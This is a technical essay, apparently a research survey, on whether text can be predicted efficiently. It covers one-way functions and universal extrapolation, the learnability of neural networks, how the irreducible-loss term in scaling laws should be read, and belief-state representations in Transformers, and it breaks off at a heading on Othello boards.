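Suppose first that we know the source, a program that turns coin flips into text, and have read its first page. We could look for coin flips that produce this page, run the program on them, and see what it writes next. If we repeated this, choosing at random each time among all the coin flips that produce the page, we would get the right probabilities for the text that follows. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as the ability to recover coin flips in this way for every efficient source.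 The map from coin flips to the first page is easy to compute, so if no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can invert it. With additional steps that use hash functions, the algorithm can choose among the possible coin flips with equal probability.

If the source is unknown, Impagliazzo and Levin replace it with a universal machine that reads coin flips as a program and its input, and stops after T steps. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. If the true source has a program of ℓ bits that runs in time T, the machine picks that program with probability about 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is therefore at least about 2^(−ℓ) times the true probability of x, so predicting with M instead of the true source adds at most about ℓ bits of log loss over the whole sequence. For a 1,000-bit program and a million bits of data, that is at most about 0.001 bits of added loss per bit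 of data. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prediction in 1964, without a time limit.

Computing M(x) exactly would require counting all the coin-flip sequences that lead to x, but an algorithm that inverts functions can estimate it:

1. Use a random hash function to select a set of 2^j coin-flip sequences.
2. Ask the inverter to find one in the set that makes the machine print x.
3. Repeat with larger j until it succeeds.

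If one sequence in 1,000 leads to x, a set of 16 rarely contains such a sequence, while a set of 16,384 almost always does. The smallest successful j estimates M(x) to within a factor of 8 for at least two thirds of the hash functions, and more computation makes the estimate as accurate as desired. Dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x) gives the probability that the next bit is 1.

The method also covers a fixed seed, since the seed can count as some of the source's coin flips. Without one-way functions, prediction would therefore be feasible for almost every seed, whether fresh or fixed. Conversely, any one-way function gives a pseudorandom function, whose values no efficient predictor can extrapolate.

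The theorem doesn't identify which sources are hard. If one-way functions exist, then pseudorandom functions with random keys are hard to extrapolate, but English and the weather may or may not be. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that hard sources exist exactly when every efficient algorithm for finding the length of a string's shortest fast program fails on a noticeable fraction of random strings, but this condition doesn't identify the hard sources either.

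### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds, all consistent with what researchers have proved. They differ in how hard it is to solve NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. The last column applies Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem to each world.

| World | What is true there | Can an efficient predictor extrapolate every efficiently samplable source? |
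|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | yes |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | yes |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | yes |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | no |
| Cryptomania | public-key encryption is possible | no |

Impagliazzo explains the worlds with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem he can't solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one may take the teacher about as long as it takes Gauss to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily pose hard problems but can't know their answers. If a program produced problems together with their answers, Gauss could recover the program's coin flips from a problem and use them to compute the answer.

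Pessiland matters for prediction because the writer of a text often knows something the reader has to infer. In Pessiland, if an efficient program could have written the text, an efficient predictor could infer what comes next nearly as well as any predictor could. Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania the closest to the real world because RSA appeared to be secure.

Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks for arbitrary efficient programs or circuits, from the hardest to the easiest:

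- extrapolating sequences
- learning to generate new samples from a distribution
- predicting labels nearly as well as the best small circuit, even if no circuit fits them exactly
- PAC learning with the option to look up chosen labels
- predicting slightly better than chance when the circuit and the examples both come from efficiently samplable distributions.

An efficient method for any of these tasks gives an efficient method for every task below it. All five are feasible in Heuristica. If one-way functions exist, none of them is feasible, because an efficient method for even the last task would break pseudorandom functions.

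Goldberg and colleagues' version of extrapolation is more demanding than Impagliazzo and Levin's because it must work for every program up to a given length. When the universal machine is fed coin flips, it runs a particular 1,000-bit program with probability about 2^(−1000), so an estimate that is accurate for most coin flips could still fail for that program. Such a program might contain a long constant that makes its output unusually hard to predict. The harder tasks on the list may therefore be infeasible even in Pessiland, and their exact relation to the five worlds is an open question.

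### Why P ≠ NP is probably not enough

In Heuristica and Pessiland, P differs from NP, yet every efficiently samplable source is predictable. So P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply that hard-to-predict sources of this kind exist, unless someone rules out both worlds. P ≠ NP might still imply that PAC learning of circuits is hard in the worst case, but Applebaum and colleagues showed that the usual kinds of proof are unlikely to establish this implication.

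Such a proof would convert a Boolean formula into a program that produces labelled examples, so that a learner's success or failure shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If there are no one-way functions, then given a new input x, one could recover coin flips that make the program produce x, run the program on them, and read off the label. For typical formulas, this predicts labels as well as the learner would, so it can replace the learner. The proof would then give an efficient algorithm for typical instances of satisfiability.

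A proof of this kind would therefore show that any NP problem that is hard on average gives a one-way function. This would rule out Pessiland and be a major breakthrough in cryptography. Applebaum and colleagues show that the simplest conversions would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a generalization of P = NP that most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Their results don't cover proofs that query the learner in many rounds, with each round depending on the previous answers.

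### Structure that training can follow

Language models predict text well, although nobody has an efficient method for learning arbitrary circuits. Goldberg and colleagues note that these facts are consistent, because trained networks aren't known to learn unrestricted circuits or to break standard cryptography. The rules in natural data may have properties that make them easier to learn than arbitrary circuits.

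Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied one such property. With bits written as +1 and −1, consider the function

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2⋯x10.

Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 30-bit inputs, where the label was a sum whose last term is the parity of ten bits. The network learned the whole sum almost perfectly, and it learned the terms in order of length. The same network, with the same settings, learned nothing when the label was only the last term.

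The shorter terms make the search much easier. A parity of 10 bits out of 30 could use any of 30,045,015 subsets, and testing smaller subsets doesn't help find the right one. With the staircase, a learner can first find the only single bit that correlates with the label, then the bit whose parity with the first correlates with the label, and so on. This requires checking at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates.

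In general, a function has the staircase property if every term with two or more bits contains another term exactly one bit shorter, and the terms' coefficients are neither too small nor too large. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network trained one layer at a time can learn such functions from uniformly random inputs in time polynomial in the number of bits and terms. The network's connections are random and its weights start at zero, so it has no built-in learning algorithm.

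A missing step makes the search harder. If the terms jumped from x1x2 to x1x2⋯x6, the learner would have to find four bits at once, among 20,475 possible combinations. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn some staircases that have only the upper steps, so gradient training seems to need the short terms first. A statistical query learner can learn these staircases by starting from the parity of all the bits, which is always one of the terms, and removing one bit at a time.

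Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz studied a similar property in tree-shaped circuits, in which every gate combines the outputs of two gates below it. Gradient training succeeds if the gates correlate with the final label. Suppose the label is (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with random inputs. When the first AND outputs 1, the label is always 1, and otherwise it is 1 only a quarter of the time. A learner can therefore detect that gate without knowing the rest of the circuit. If every gate is an XOR instead, the first gate's output gives no information about the label. According to Abbe and colleagues, the result that gradient training succeeds requires a network whose architecture matches the circuit.

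Natural inputs are also rarely uniform, which can make even a parity correlate with individual input bits. Suppose each of 30 bits is independently +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and the label is the product of ten of them. The covariance between the label and a bit is then about 0.05 for those ten bits and zero for the others, so a few thousand examples are enough to identify the ten.

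Abbe and colleagues motivate their work with images, where a network might recognise doors and wheels before it recognises cars. But their theorem concerns functions of random bits, and it doesn't show that images or text have the staircase property.

### Networks with random weights

Another possibility is that hard networks need carefully chosen weights and typical weights are easy to learn. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) that, for any fixed depth and error, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn most networks with random weights to within that error. The networks are only "almost" learnable because the exponent in the running time grows as the allowed error shrinks. Chen and colleagues' hardness result for networks with two hidden layers applies only to learners that reach an error of 1/poly(d).

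Daniely and Vardi's earlier paper, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020), showed that, under the assumption about random K-SAT formulas, no efficient algorithm can learn most two-layer networks with normally distributed weights if it must succeed on every input distribution. This is compatible with the positive result because the hard input distribution may depend on the weights, while the positive result fixes the input distribution before drawing the weights and allows a fixed error.

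Karchmer similarly distinguishes two average-case versions of PAC learning. In his version, most rules must be learnable on every input distribution. An earlier, weaker version allows each distribution to have its own small set of unlearnable rules. Natural data could fit either version. For instance, an image and its label come from the same world, so the inputs may depend on the rule.

The 2020 paper cites a proof that statistical query learners can't learn random networks with sign activations whose depth grows faster than the logarithm of the input size. This is consistent with the positive result, which covers only fixed depths.

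Some hardness results combine simple inputs with weights that aren't finely tuned. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved that, if suitable local pseudorandom generators exist, three-layer networks with Gaussian inputs remain hard to learn even with small random noise added to their weights. Chen and colleagues proved without any cryptographic assumption that statistical query learners can't efficiently learn networks with two hidden layers to small error on Gaussian inputs. Their proof also works for many other symmetric distributions with independent coordinates.

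However, the networks in these proofs grow with the number of inputs. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm for networks without constant terms whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs when the network's size and the target error are fixed. The running time can grow very quickly with the network's size. Natural rules might therefore be learnable because they have few parts, even if they depend on thousands of inputs.

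### Hidden inputs in real text

Real text collections contain cryptographic output. Web pages include encrypted messages, public keys and digital signatures. Software documentation includes the 40-digit hexadecimal identifiers that Git, a program for tracking changes to files, computes with a hash function. Unless the hashed data appear earlier in the text, the identifier looks like 160 random bits to a predictor with limited computation.

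Compressed files also look random, but they have no secret key. A predictor could decompress the part it has read, predict how the original continues, and compress the result. This is feasible whenever the original is easy to predict, although a network may not learn to do it. The presence of such material doesn't show how much of a model's loss comes from it, or that ordinary prose has similar structure.

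Ordinary prose depends on hidden causes, such as the writer's plans and beliefs or events the text doesn't mention. These resemble a generator's seed because both must be inferred from the output. But the resemblance is limited, since writers usually want readers to understand them. Suppose a text contains 21 independent clues to a yes-or-no fact, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 83% of the time, and a learner can discover how useful each clue is separately. If the fact were instead the parity of 21 random bits, knowing any 20 of them would not help predict it.

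Some writers hide information, and natural processes don't necessarily leave clues. A cause may also affect the text only through a combination of many details. So hidden causes could make some text computationally hard to predict, but nobody has shown that they do in ordinary prose.

The success of trained models is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Researchers publish successes and choose benchmarks on which models can make progress. When a model fails to find structure, the data look like noise, and researchers rarely write papers about them. Guo and Liu could recognise such a failure in their automata only because they knew the rules. In natural data, the only sign of a missed rule is a higher loss.

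### How to tell the difference

If a new method lowers the loss on a dataset, the earlier models had missed some structure. But a loss that no method lowers could mean either that there is no structure left to learn or that the methods tried so far can't find it.

A more informative test gives the model the suspected hidden input in advance. Let S be the hidden input, b the number of bits needed to state it, and X the text. Then

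H(X) ≤ H(S) + H(X|S) ≤ b + (the model's loss on X after reading S).

If the b-bit hint lowers the model's loss on X by more than b bits on average, the original loss must have exceeded the Shannon entropy by at least the average reduction minus b. For example, if a 300-bit summary of the ending lowered the loss on mystery novels by an average of 200 bits, ordinary uncertainty about the plot could explain the reduction. If it lowered the loss by an average of 5,000 bits, the unaided model's loss must have been at least 4,700 bits per novel above the entropy.

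The excess might still be due to poor training. If it shrank steadily as models and training improved, natural data would be more likely to have structure that training can follow. If the excess persisted while the hint continued to help, that would be evidence of hardness, though not proof. A computational gap is possible only if each text needs its own hint, like a fresh seed, so one could also check whether a single hint works for every text, like a fixed seed.

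The test can only detect hidden inputs that someone knows or can guess. It works well for ciphers and simulations, where researchers can record the seed. For most text, nobody has a record of everything that influenced the writer, so a small gain from one hint doesn't rule out a larger gain from another.

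## What the irreducible loss in scaling laws measures

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Researchers usually describe the fall with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five values come from fitting the formula to many training runs. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E, the irreducible loss or floor, is what remains. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this formula in 2022 in the paper on their Chinchilla model.

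The loss identity guarantees only that no predictor's average loss is below the entropy of the text. E equals that entropy only if ever larger models trained in the same way converge on the true distribution. Many researchers nevertheless read E as the entropy. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from the identity and calls its entropy term the irreducible loss.

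### Why a fit can't settle the question

Suppose one token in a thousand is the last hexadecimal digit of a random number, and the text has already given that number in encrypted form. With RSA, the encrypted number determines the original, so the digit adds nothing to the entropy. But if RSA is secure, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than assigning equal probability to all 16 values, which gives a loss of 4 bits. The digits therefore add 4/1,000 = 0.004 bits per token to the loss of every feasible model. This part of the loss would not fall in any training run, so the fit would include it in E.

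Loss that falls slowly can also look constant. If 0.5 bits of the loss fell by 2% with every tenfold increase in compute, that part would fall by only about 0.02 bits over a hundredfold increase. A fit would include most of the 0.5 bits in E, although they would eventually disappear with enough compute.

Even when the formula is right, E is hard to estimate because changes in the exponents can offset changes in E. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, measuring loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the fit gave A = 71.8 and B = 94.9 for Transformers. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, these values give a size term of 0.49 and a data term of 0.15. The model's measured loss was 2.17, which leaves about 1.53 for E.

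If the exponent of the size term is halved and the term itself is doubled to 0.98, the new term falls just as fast as the old one near 7 billion parameters, but E drops to about 1.04. Over the next tenfold increase in size, the two versions differ by only about 0.02 nats, which is less than the 0.03-nat error Merrill and colleagues' unconstrained fit made in predicting the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model.

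### Fitted floors from 2022 to 2026

The original Chinchilla fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data points from a figure in the paper, refitted the same formula, and got 1.82. This reduced the estimated gap between E and the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, from 0.25 nats per token to 0.16. Both values of E are now mainly of historical interest, since later studies use other data and tokenizers. E depends on how much text a token covers, so its values aren't directly comparable between studies with different tokenizers.

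The choice of formula can matter even more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same results. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer formula, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size, gave a floor of zero. The Farseer formula also fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. On three larger runs outside the fitted range, its errors were about 1% or less, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the Chinchilla formula.

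Code must have some entropy, because programmers choose names and write comments freely, yet Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no theoretical limit to improvement on it. With unlimited data, the fitted Farseer formula gives a loss of 0.18 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the largest in the fit, and 0.01 for one with a trillion. It also gives an infinitely large model a loss of almost zero however little data it trains on, which can't be right. So a formula that is more accurate for the next tenfold increase in scale may still be a worse guide to the limit.

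Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models that process images through a separate, pretrained encoder with models that read the pixels directly. They fitted one value of E for text, 0.607, and another for text that accompanies images, 0.403, and used the same two values for both kinds of model. To test how much their conclusions depended on E, they then fixed it at values from 0.05 to 1.45 times the fitted one and refitted everything else.

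At the lowest value of E, the exponent for models with an encoder fell from 0.300 to 0.144 on the image task. The models without an encoder still improved faster at every value of E tested. However, changing E by 10% in either direction moved the predicted amount of compute at which they would catch up between 4.8 × 10^21 and 9.0 × 10^21 operations.

Chen, Ni and colleagues had only six data points per model family on this task, spanning about a tenfold range of compute. They describe the shared floor as an assumption about the data and say their measurements can't identify the true limit. The assumption also holds only if both architectures lose all their specific disadvantages as they grow.

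Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid the problem of tokenizers by measuring loss per byte. For small byte-level models with at most 512 bytes of context, they use a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of public models. The best model they tested under these conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The measured value is more reliable than the extrapolated one because, apart from sampling error, the entropy can't exceed a loss that a model has achieved, provided the model hasn't memorised the test text.

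For a second estimate, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web pages collected in August 2026, which public models were less likely to have seen. Fitting a common floor to five model families gave 0.458 bits per byte, with a range of 0.375 to 0.508. They cut the range off at 0.481 because that was the lowest loss any model had achieved on the text. The two estimates differ partly because the texts differ and partly because the second allowed more context. They call the uncertainty in the floor the most important limitation of their results.

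### Three accounts of the floor

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) treats the irreducible loss as H(Y|X), the entropy of the output Y given the input X. This uncertainty can come from missing information that could be added to the input, such as a document the model hasn't read, or from the lack of a fixed answer, as when the right answer depends on a reader's taste.

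Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, and the prompt narrows them to four. This reduces the entropy of the answer from 3 bits to 2, so the prompt has resolved a third of the uncertainty. If a document narrows the four answers to two, it resolves another third. If only taste decides between those two, nothing added to the prompt will resolve the last third. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves, and proves that no model can exceed it.

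The proof is sound, but it allows the predictor unlimited computation. Majumdar says arithmetic and formal proofs have an accuracy ceiling of 100%, because the input fully determines the answer. By the same standard, factoring a 600-digit number has an accuracy ceiling of 100% and a loss floor of zero. H(Y|X) is therefore a lower bound on the loss feasible models can reach, and the two are equal only if those models can approach the best possible predictions.

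Merrill and colleagues theorize that the irreducible loss can depend on the architecture. They build on a model of scaling laws by Eric Michaud and others. That model treats language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, some much more common than others. Each token depends on one task, and a network learns a task once it has seen enough examples of it. The loss falls smoothly because the network learns the tasks one after another, from most common to rarest.

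Merrill and colleagues add the assumption that an architecture can't express a fraction ε of the tasks. Learning a task lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ if the architecture can express it, and by a possibly smaller amount Δ′ if the architecture can only approximate it. If L₀ is the loss on tokens whose task the network hasn't learned, the floor is

L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′.

If L₀ = 8 bits, Δ = 6 bits and Δ′ = 2 bits, an architecture that can express every task has a floor of 2 bits, and one that can't express 5% of them has a floor of 2.2 bits. If Δ′ instead equals Δ, both have the same floor. The less expressive architecture may then differ only in needing more parameters or data, for example because it has to memorise common cases instead of learning a general method.

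To test this, they compared Transformers with hybrid models, which replace three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers. Hybrids can express some tasks that neither kind of layer can express alone. The fits showed no clear difference in E, but the hybrids had a lower data coefficient B (83.7 against 94.9), which suggests they learned more from the same data. The results therefore fit the version of the theory with equal floors better, though Merrill and colleagues warn that more precise estimates of E could change this.

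One of their results doesn't fit the theory well. Removing a feature thought to make the recurrent layers more expressive hardly affected the scaling curves, so the hybrids' advantage may have another cause. The theory also leaves out rules that would raise the loss floor for every architecture because a network can express them but can't learn them through training. One example is a pseudorandom generator with a fixed 128-bit seed.

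Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the shape of the curve from the statistics of language. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of the first t tokens of text is about

ht + c × t^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Here h is the entropy rate, the average number of bits per token that remain unpredictable however much text one has read. It corresponds to E. The second term is information that a reader must learn from the text itself. Per token, it shrinks as t^(β−1), so even an ideal predictor approaches h slowly.

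Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token is a number k and a bit that always has the same value for that k, like a statement of fact number k. Some facts come up much more often than others. Predicting the bit adds 1 bit to the loss the first time a fact appears and nothing afterwards, so the excess loss is the probability that the next fact is new. With β = 0.8, a value that other researchers estimated from large text collections, the excess falls as t^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as much data.

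The estimate of β comes from a practical compressor, so it applies to efficient predictors and may not hold for an unlimited one. Suppose the facts in the Santa Fe process came from a pseudorandom function with a fixed 128-bit key instead of coin flips. All the facts together would then contain only 128 bits of information, and an unlimited predictor would soon be able to predict them all. An efficient learner would still have to memorise them one by one, and its loss curve would look the same as before. The computational difficulty therefore slows the approach to the floor without raising it. If every k were new, however, no fact would ever repeat, and the difficulty would add a full bit per token to the floor.

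### Structure and randomness in text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues divide a dataset's information differently, into epiplexity (the bits needed to describe the model) and time-bounded entropy (the bits the model leaves unpredictable). They estimated both for web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. In all three, the time-bounded entropy was far larger than the epiplexity. Images contain a lot of information, but most of it is fine variation in pixel values that the networks couldn't predict.

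A rough calculation for Merrill and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Transformer gives a similar result. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 14 gigabytes. Its loss of 2.17 nats (3.1 bits) per token adds up to about 2.3 terabytes over 5.9 trillion tokens, if its loss on the training text is close to that on the test text. The model is therefore at most about 0.6% of the total description.

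The division depends on the compute budget. Time-bounded entropy is usually higher than E because it includes loss that the formula assigns to the size and data terms. It also doesn't distinguish a coin flip from an encrypted digit.

### Separating the contributions

A measured floor can include loss from information missing from the text, from predictions that no efficient program can make, and from limits of the architecture or training method. The hexadecimal digit can illustrate all three. In each row of the table, the digit is one token in a thousand and the model's loss on it is 4 bits, so the loss curves look the same.

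| What causes the loss | The digit | A test that would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | the result of rolling a 16-sided die | add the missing information to the context |
| Infeasible prediction | the last digit of a number that the text has given only in encrypted form | put the number before its encryption |
| Architecture or training | the last digit of a hash of the previous paragraph | change the network, or let it write out the calculation |

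A model can be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are accurate on average, even when its loss is above the entropy. A model that gives each value a probability of 1/16 is perfectly calibrated in every row. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied a simple correction for miscalibration to 45 public models, and it lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. This small reduction is little evidence of how close their loss is to the entropy, since a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is also calibrated.

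Synthetic data can isolate the part of the loss that comes from missing information, because the researcher knows the entropy. One could train models of several sizes on a Santa Fe process, fit the formula, and compare E with the known value of h. Any large difference would come from the models or the extrapolation. For natural text, one can lengthen the context or add a relevant document and see how far E falls. The document may also help by supplying a result the model would otherwise have to compute, so its length has to count against the gain, as in the earlier test with hints.

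Reversing the order of the data leaves the total entropy unchanged. If the fits are accurate and the floors for the two directions differ, the higher floor must exceed the entropy by at least the difference. In the experiments described earlier, the small gap in loss between forward and backward text was still growing with model size, so it isn't yet clear whether the floors differ. Even if they do, that wouldn't show whether the harder direction is infeasible or only hard for these networks.

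Extra reasoning steps can help show whether part of a model's loss comes from limited computation. If the model writes the steps using only the text it has already read, they can't add any information about the next token. A lower average loss would therefore show that the original loss included a calculation the model could have done with more time. The steps must not come from someone who knows the answer, because they could reveal it.

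Comparing architectures works best on data with no entropy. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on short programs in which the preceding code determined the final token. One task was to track updates to a set of variables and give the final value of one. Transformers got rapidly worse as the number of updates grew, while hybrid networks remained almost perfect. Since a similar network learned to avoid the Transformers' errors, those errors came from the Transformers' architecture or training.

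Combining several networks also shows that some loss is avoidable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models with 9.7 billion parameters that differed only in their random seeds. This lowered the loss by about 0.016 bits per byte, roughly a tenth of the models' estimated distance from the floor. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as the one all three would make on the encrypted digit.

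Researchers can measure how much searching a training method can do, although no experiment can prove that a prediction is infeasible. They could add encrypted digits to the training data with keys of 8, 16, 24 bits and so on, using a fresh key each time, and record the shortest key length at which the loss on the digits stays at 4 bits. Repeating this with larger models would show whether that length changes. For a good cipher, each additional bit of key doubles the work of a search, so a thousandfold increase in compute should raise it by only about ten bits.

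## What low loss does show about a model

If a model's loss is close to the entropy of its data, no test can easily tell the model's text from real text. Cao and Vempala make this precise for tests that are given the start of a real text and then k more tokens, either from the same text or from the model. If the model's loss exceeds the entropy by δ nats per token, the test's advantage, averaged over all positions, is at most √(kδ/2). For k = 10 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.22. The bound holds however long the test runs.

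This bound is hard to use because nobody knows the entropy of natural text. Cao and Vempala's main theorem instead compares two recurrent networks that read one token at a time. Suppose one network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a somewhat larger and slower one can't lower the loss by more than ε²/4k nats per token. Then no test that a small recurrent network can carry out has an advantage above ε.

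### Turning a test into a better model

The proof shows that any successful test can be used to lower the loss. Suppose a test flags passages of k tokens that contain a grammatical error. It flags 30% of the model's passages but only 10% of real ones, so its advantage α is 0.2. To lower the loss, we multiply the probability of each flagged passage by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and then divide the probabilities of all passages by their new total, Z = 0.946. The model now produces flagged passages 26% of the time, and its loss falls by 0.036 nats per passage.

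In general, if the test flags a share m of the model's passages and a share r of real ones, then α = m − r and the saving is

−αr − ln Z ≥ α(m − r) − α²/2 = α²/2.

Overlapping passages can't all be reweighted at once, so Cao and Vempala divide the text into consecutive passages of k tokens, using whichever of the k possible starting points gives the test the largest advantage. Reweighting these passages lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token.

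The improved model must also be a network that predicts one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it has to run both the old model and the test on every possible passage and add up the reweighted probabilities. Keeping a second copy of the whole network would double its size with every improvement. Cao and Vempala copy only the network's working memory, so it grows much more slowly.

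If a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and the next size up is barely better, then no test with a large advantage can exist, because such a test could be used to build a better network of the larger size. Nobody has to find the test to rule it out this way. The loss starts at no more than ln V nats, where V is the number of different tokens, and it can't fall below zero, so at most 4k ln V/ε² increases in size can lower it by more than ε²/4k. If one picks a starting size at random from a list ten times that long, there is about a 90% chance that the next size up lowers the loss by no more than ε²/4k.

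### What the theorem assumes

The size of the final network is proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the constants are large. With two possible tokens, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests of up to 1,000 nodes, the smallest network on the list has about 130 billion nodes.

The running time is a much bigger problem. Each improvement makes the network about 10,000 times slower in this example, and the theorem allows thousands of improvements, so the limit on running time exceeds 10^13,000 steps per token. A network with that much time could search through all 128-bit seeds, so the theorem doesn't describe efficient predictors. Cao and Vempala think such long running times are unavoidable for some data, because a small test can check a list of prime factors that no fast predictor could find.

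The theorem also requires the lowest possible loss at each size. Cao and Vempala don't analyse whether gradient descent reaches it. If training ends η nats per token above the minimum, the same argument shows only that the advantage is at most √(ε² + 4kη). With η = 0.01 in the example above, this limit rises from 0.1 to 0.64.

The theorem uses the average loss over the true distribution. How much data training would need is an open question. The tests always start from real text, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a long document that the model writes alone, where early mistakes can affect everything that follows.

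A generator with a fixed seed shows how much the theorem depends on assuming exact minimization. The theorem covers every small test, including one that contains the seed, provided the generator is small enough to fit. That test would immediately distinguish the generator's output from the predictions of a model that treats each bit as a coin flip. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network with the lowest loss closely reproduces the generator's output, although no feasible training procedure could find such a network.

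### Simple substitutes for complicated sources

Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan had proved a related result in 2009, known as a regularity theorem. Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and choose a class of tests f, also with values between 0 and 1. Then there is a function h, built from about 1/ε² of the tests by simple operations, such that

|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in the class.

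The proof starts with any constant h. Whenever some test violates the condition, we change h by adding or subtracting ε times that test, then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each step lowers the average of (g − h)² by at least ε². The average starts at no more than 1, so the process ends within 1/ε² steps. For ε = 0.1, h combines at most 100 tests.

Cao and Vempala's proof has the same structure but uses log loss instead of squared error. In both proofs, the complexity of the substitute depends on the tests and the allowed error, but not on the complexity of the source.

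For this reason, the substitute may have nothing in common with the source. Suppose g is a table of coin flips with one entry for each 100-bit input. The constant h = 1/2 almost certainly satisfies the condition for all small tests, because there are too few small tests for any to match the table by luck. Likewise, a model that assigns probability 1/2 to each bit passes every feasible test on the output of a secure generator run on fresh seeds, though the model contains no part of the generator.

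### Beliefs about hidden states

When prediction is feasible, researchers can look inside a trained network to see what it has learned. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small Transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. A predictor sees only the symbols and usually can't tell which state the hidden Markov model is in. It predicts best by keeping a probability for each state and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state.

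One of their examples is a machine that outputs 0, then 1, then a coin flip, and repeats. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point has the following beliefs:

| Symbols so far | Chance that the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the coin flip | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
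| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after. A recurrent network that merged them would make worse predictions one step later, so low loss on the next symbol also requires information about symbols further ahead. This is less obvious for a Transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols at every step.

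The main experiment used Mess3, a machine with three states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its state form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the network's last layer for every input, and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from them. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the method.

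A second machine outputs two random bits followed by their XOR, and an observer of its output can have 36 different beliefs about its state. The network's layers together contained all the information about these beliefs, though no single layer did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that didn't affect the prediction of the next symbol.

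These networks represented what a reader could infer about the machine's state, not the state itself. The machine is always in one definite state and never computes these inferences, or beliefs. Mess3 needs only three states to generate its output, but a perfect predictor needs infinitely many beliefs. The beliefs also don't show how the machine works, because infinitely many different hidden Markov models can produce the same distribution of outputs.

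Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these representations to make predictions. They studied machines with at most five states, and they expect that a model of natural language would have to compress its beliefs heavily. The theory also assumes the lowest possible loss, but on the earlier machine with a hidden noisy parity, a network can come very close to that loss without tracking the parity.

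### Othello boards

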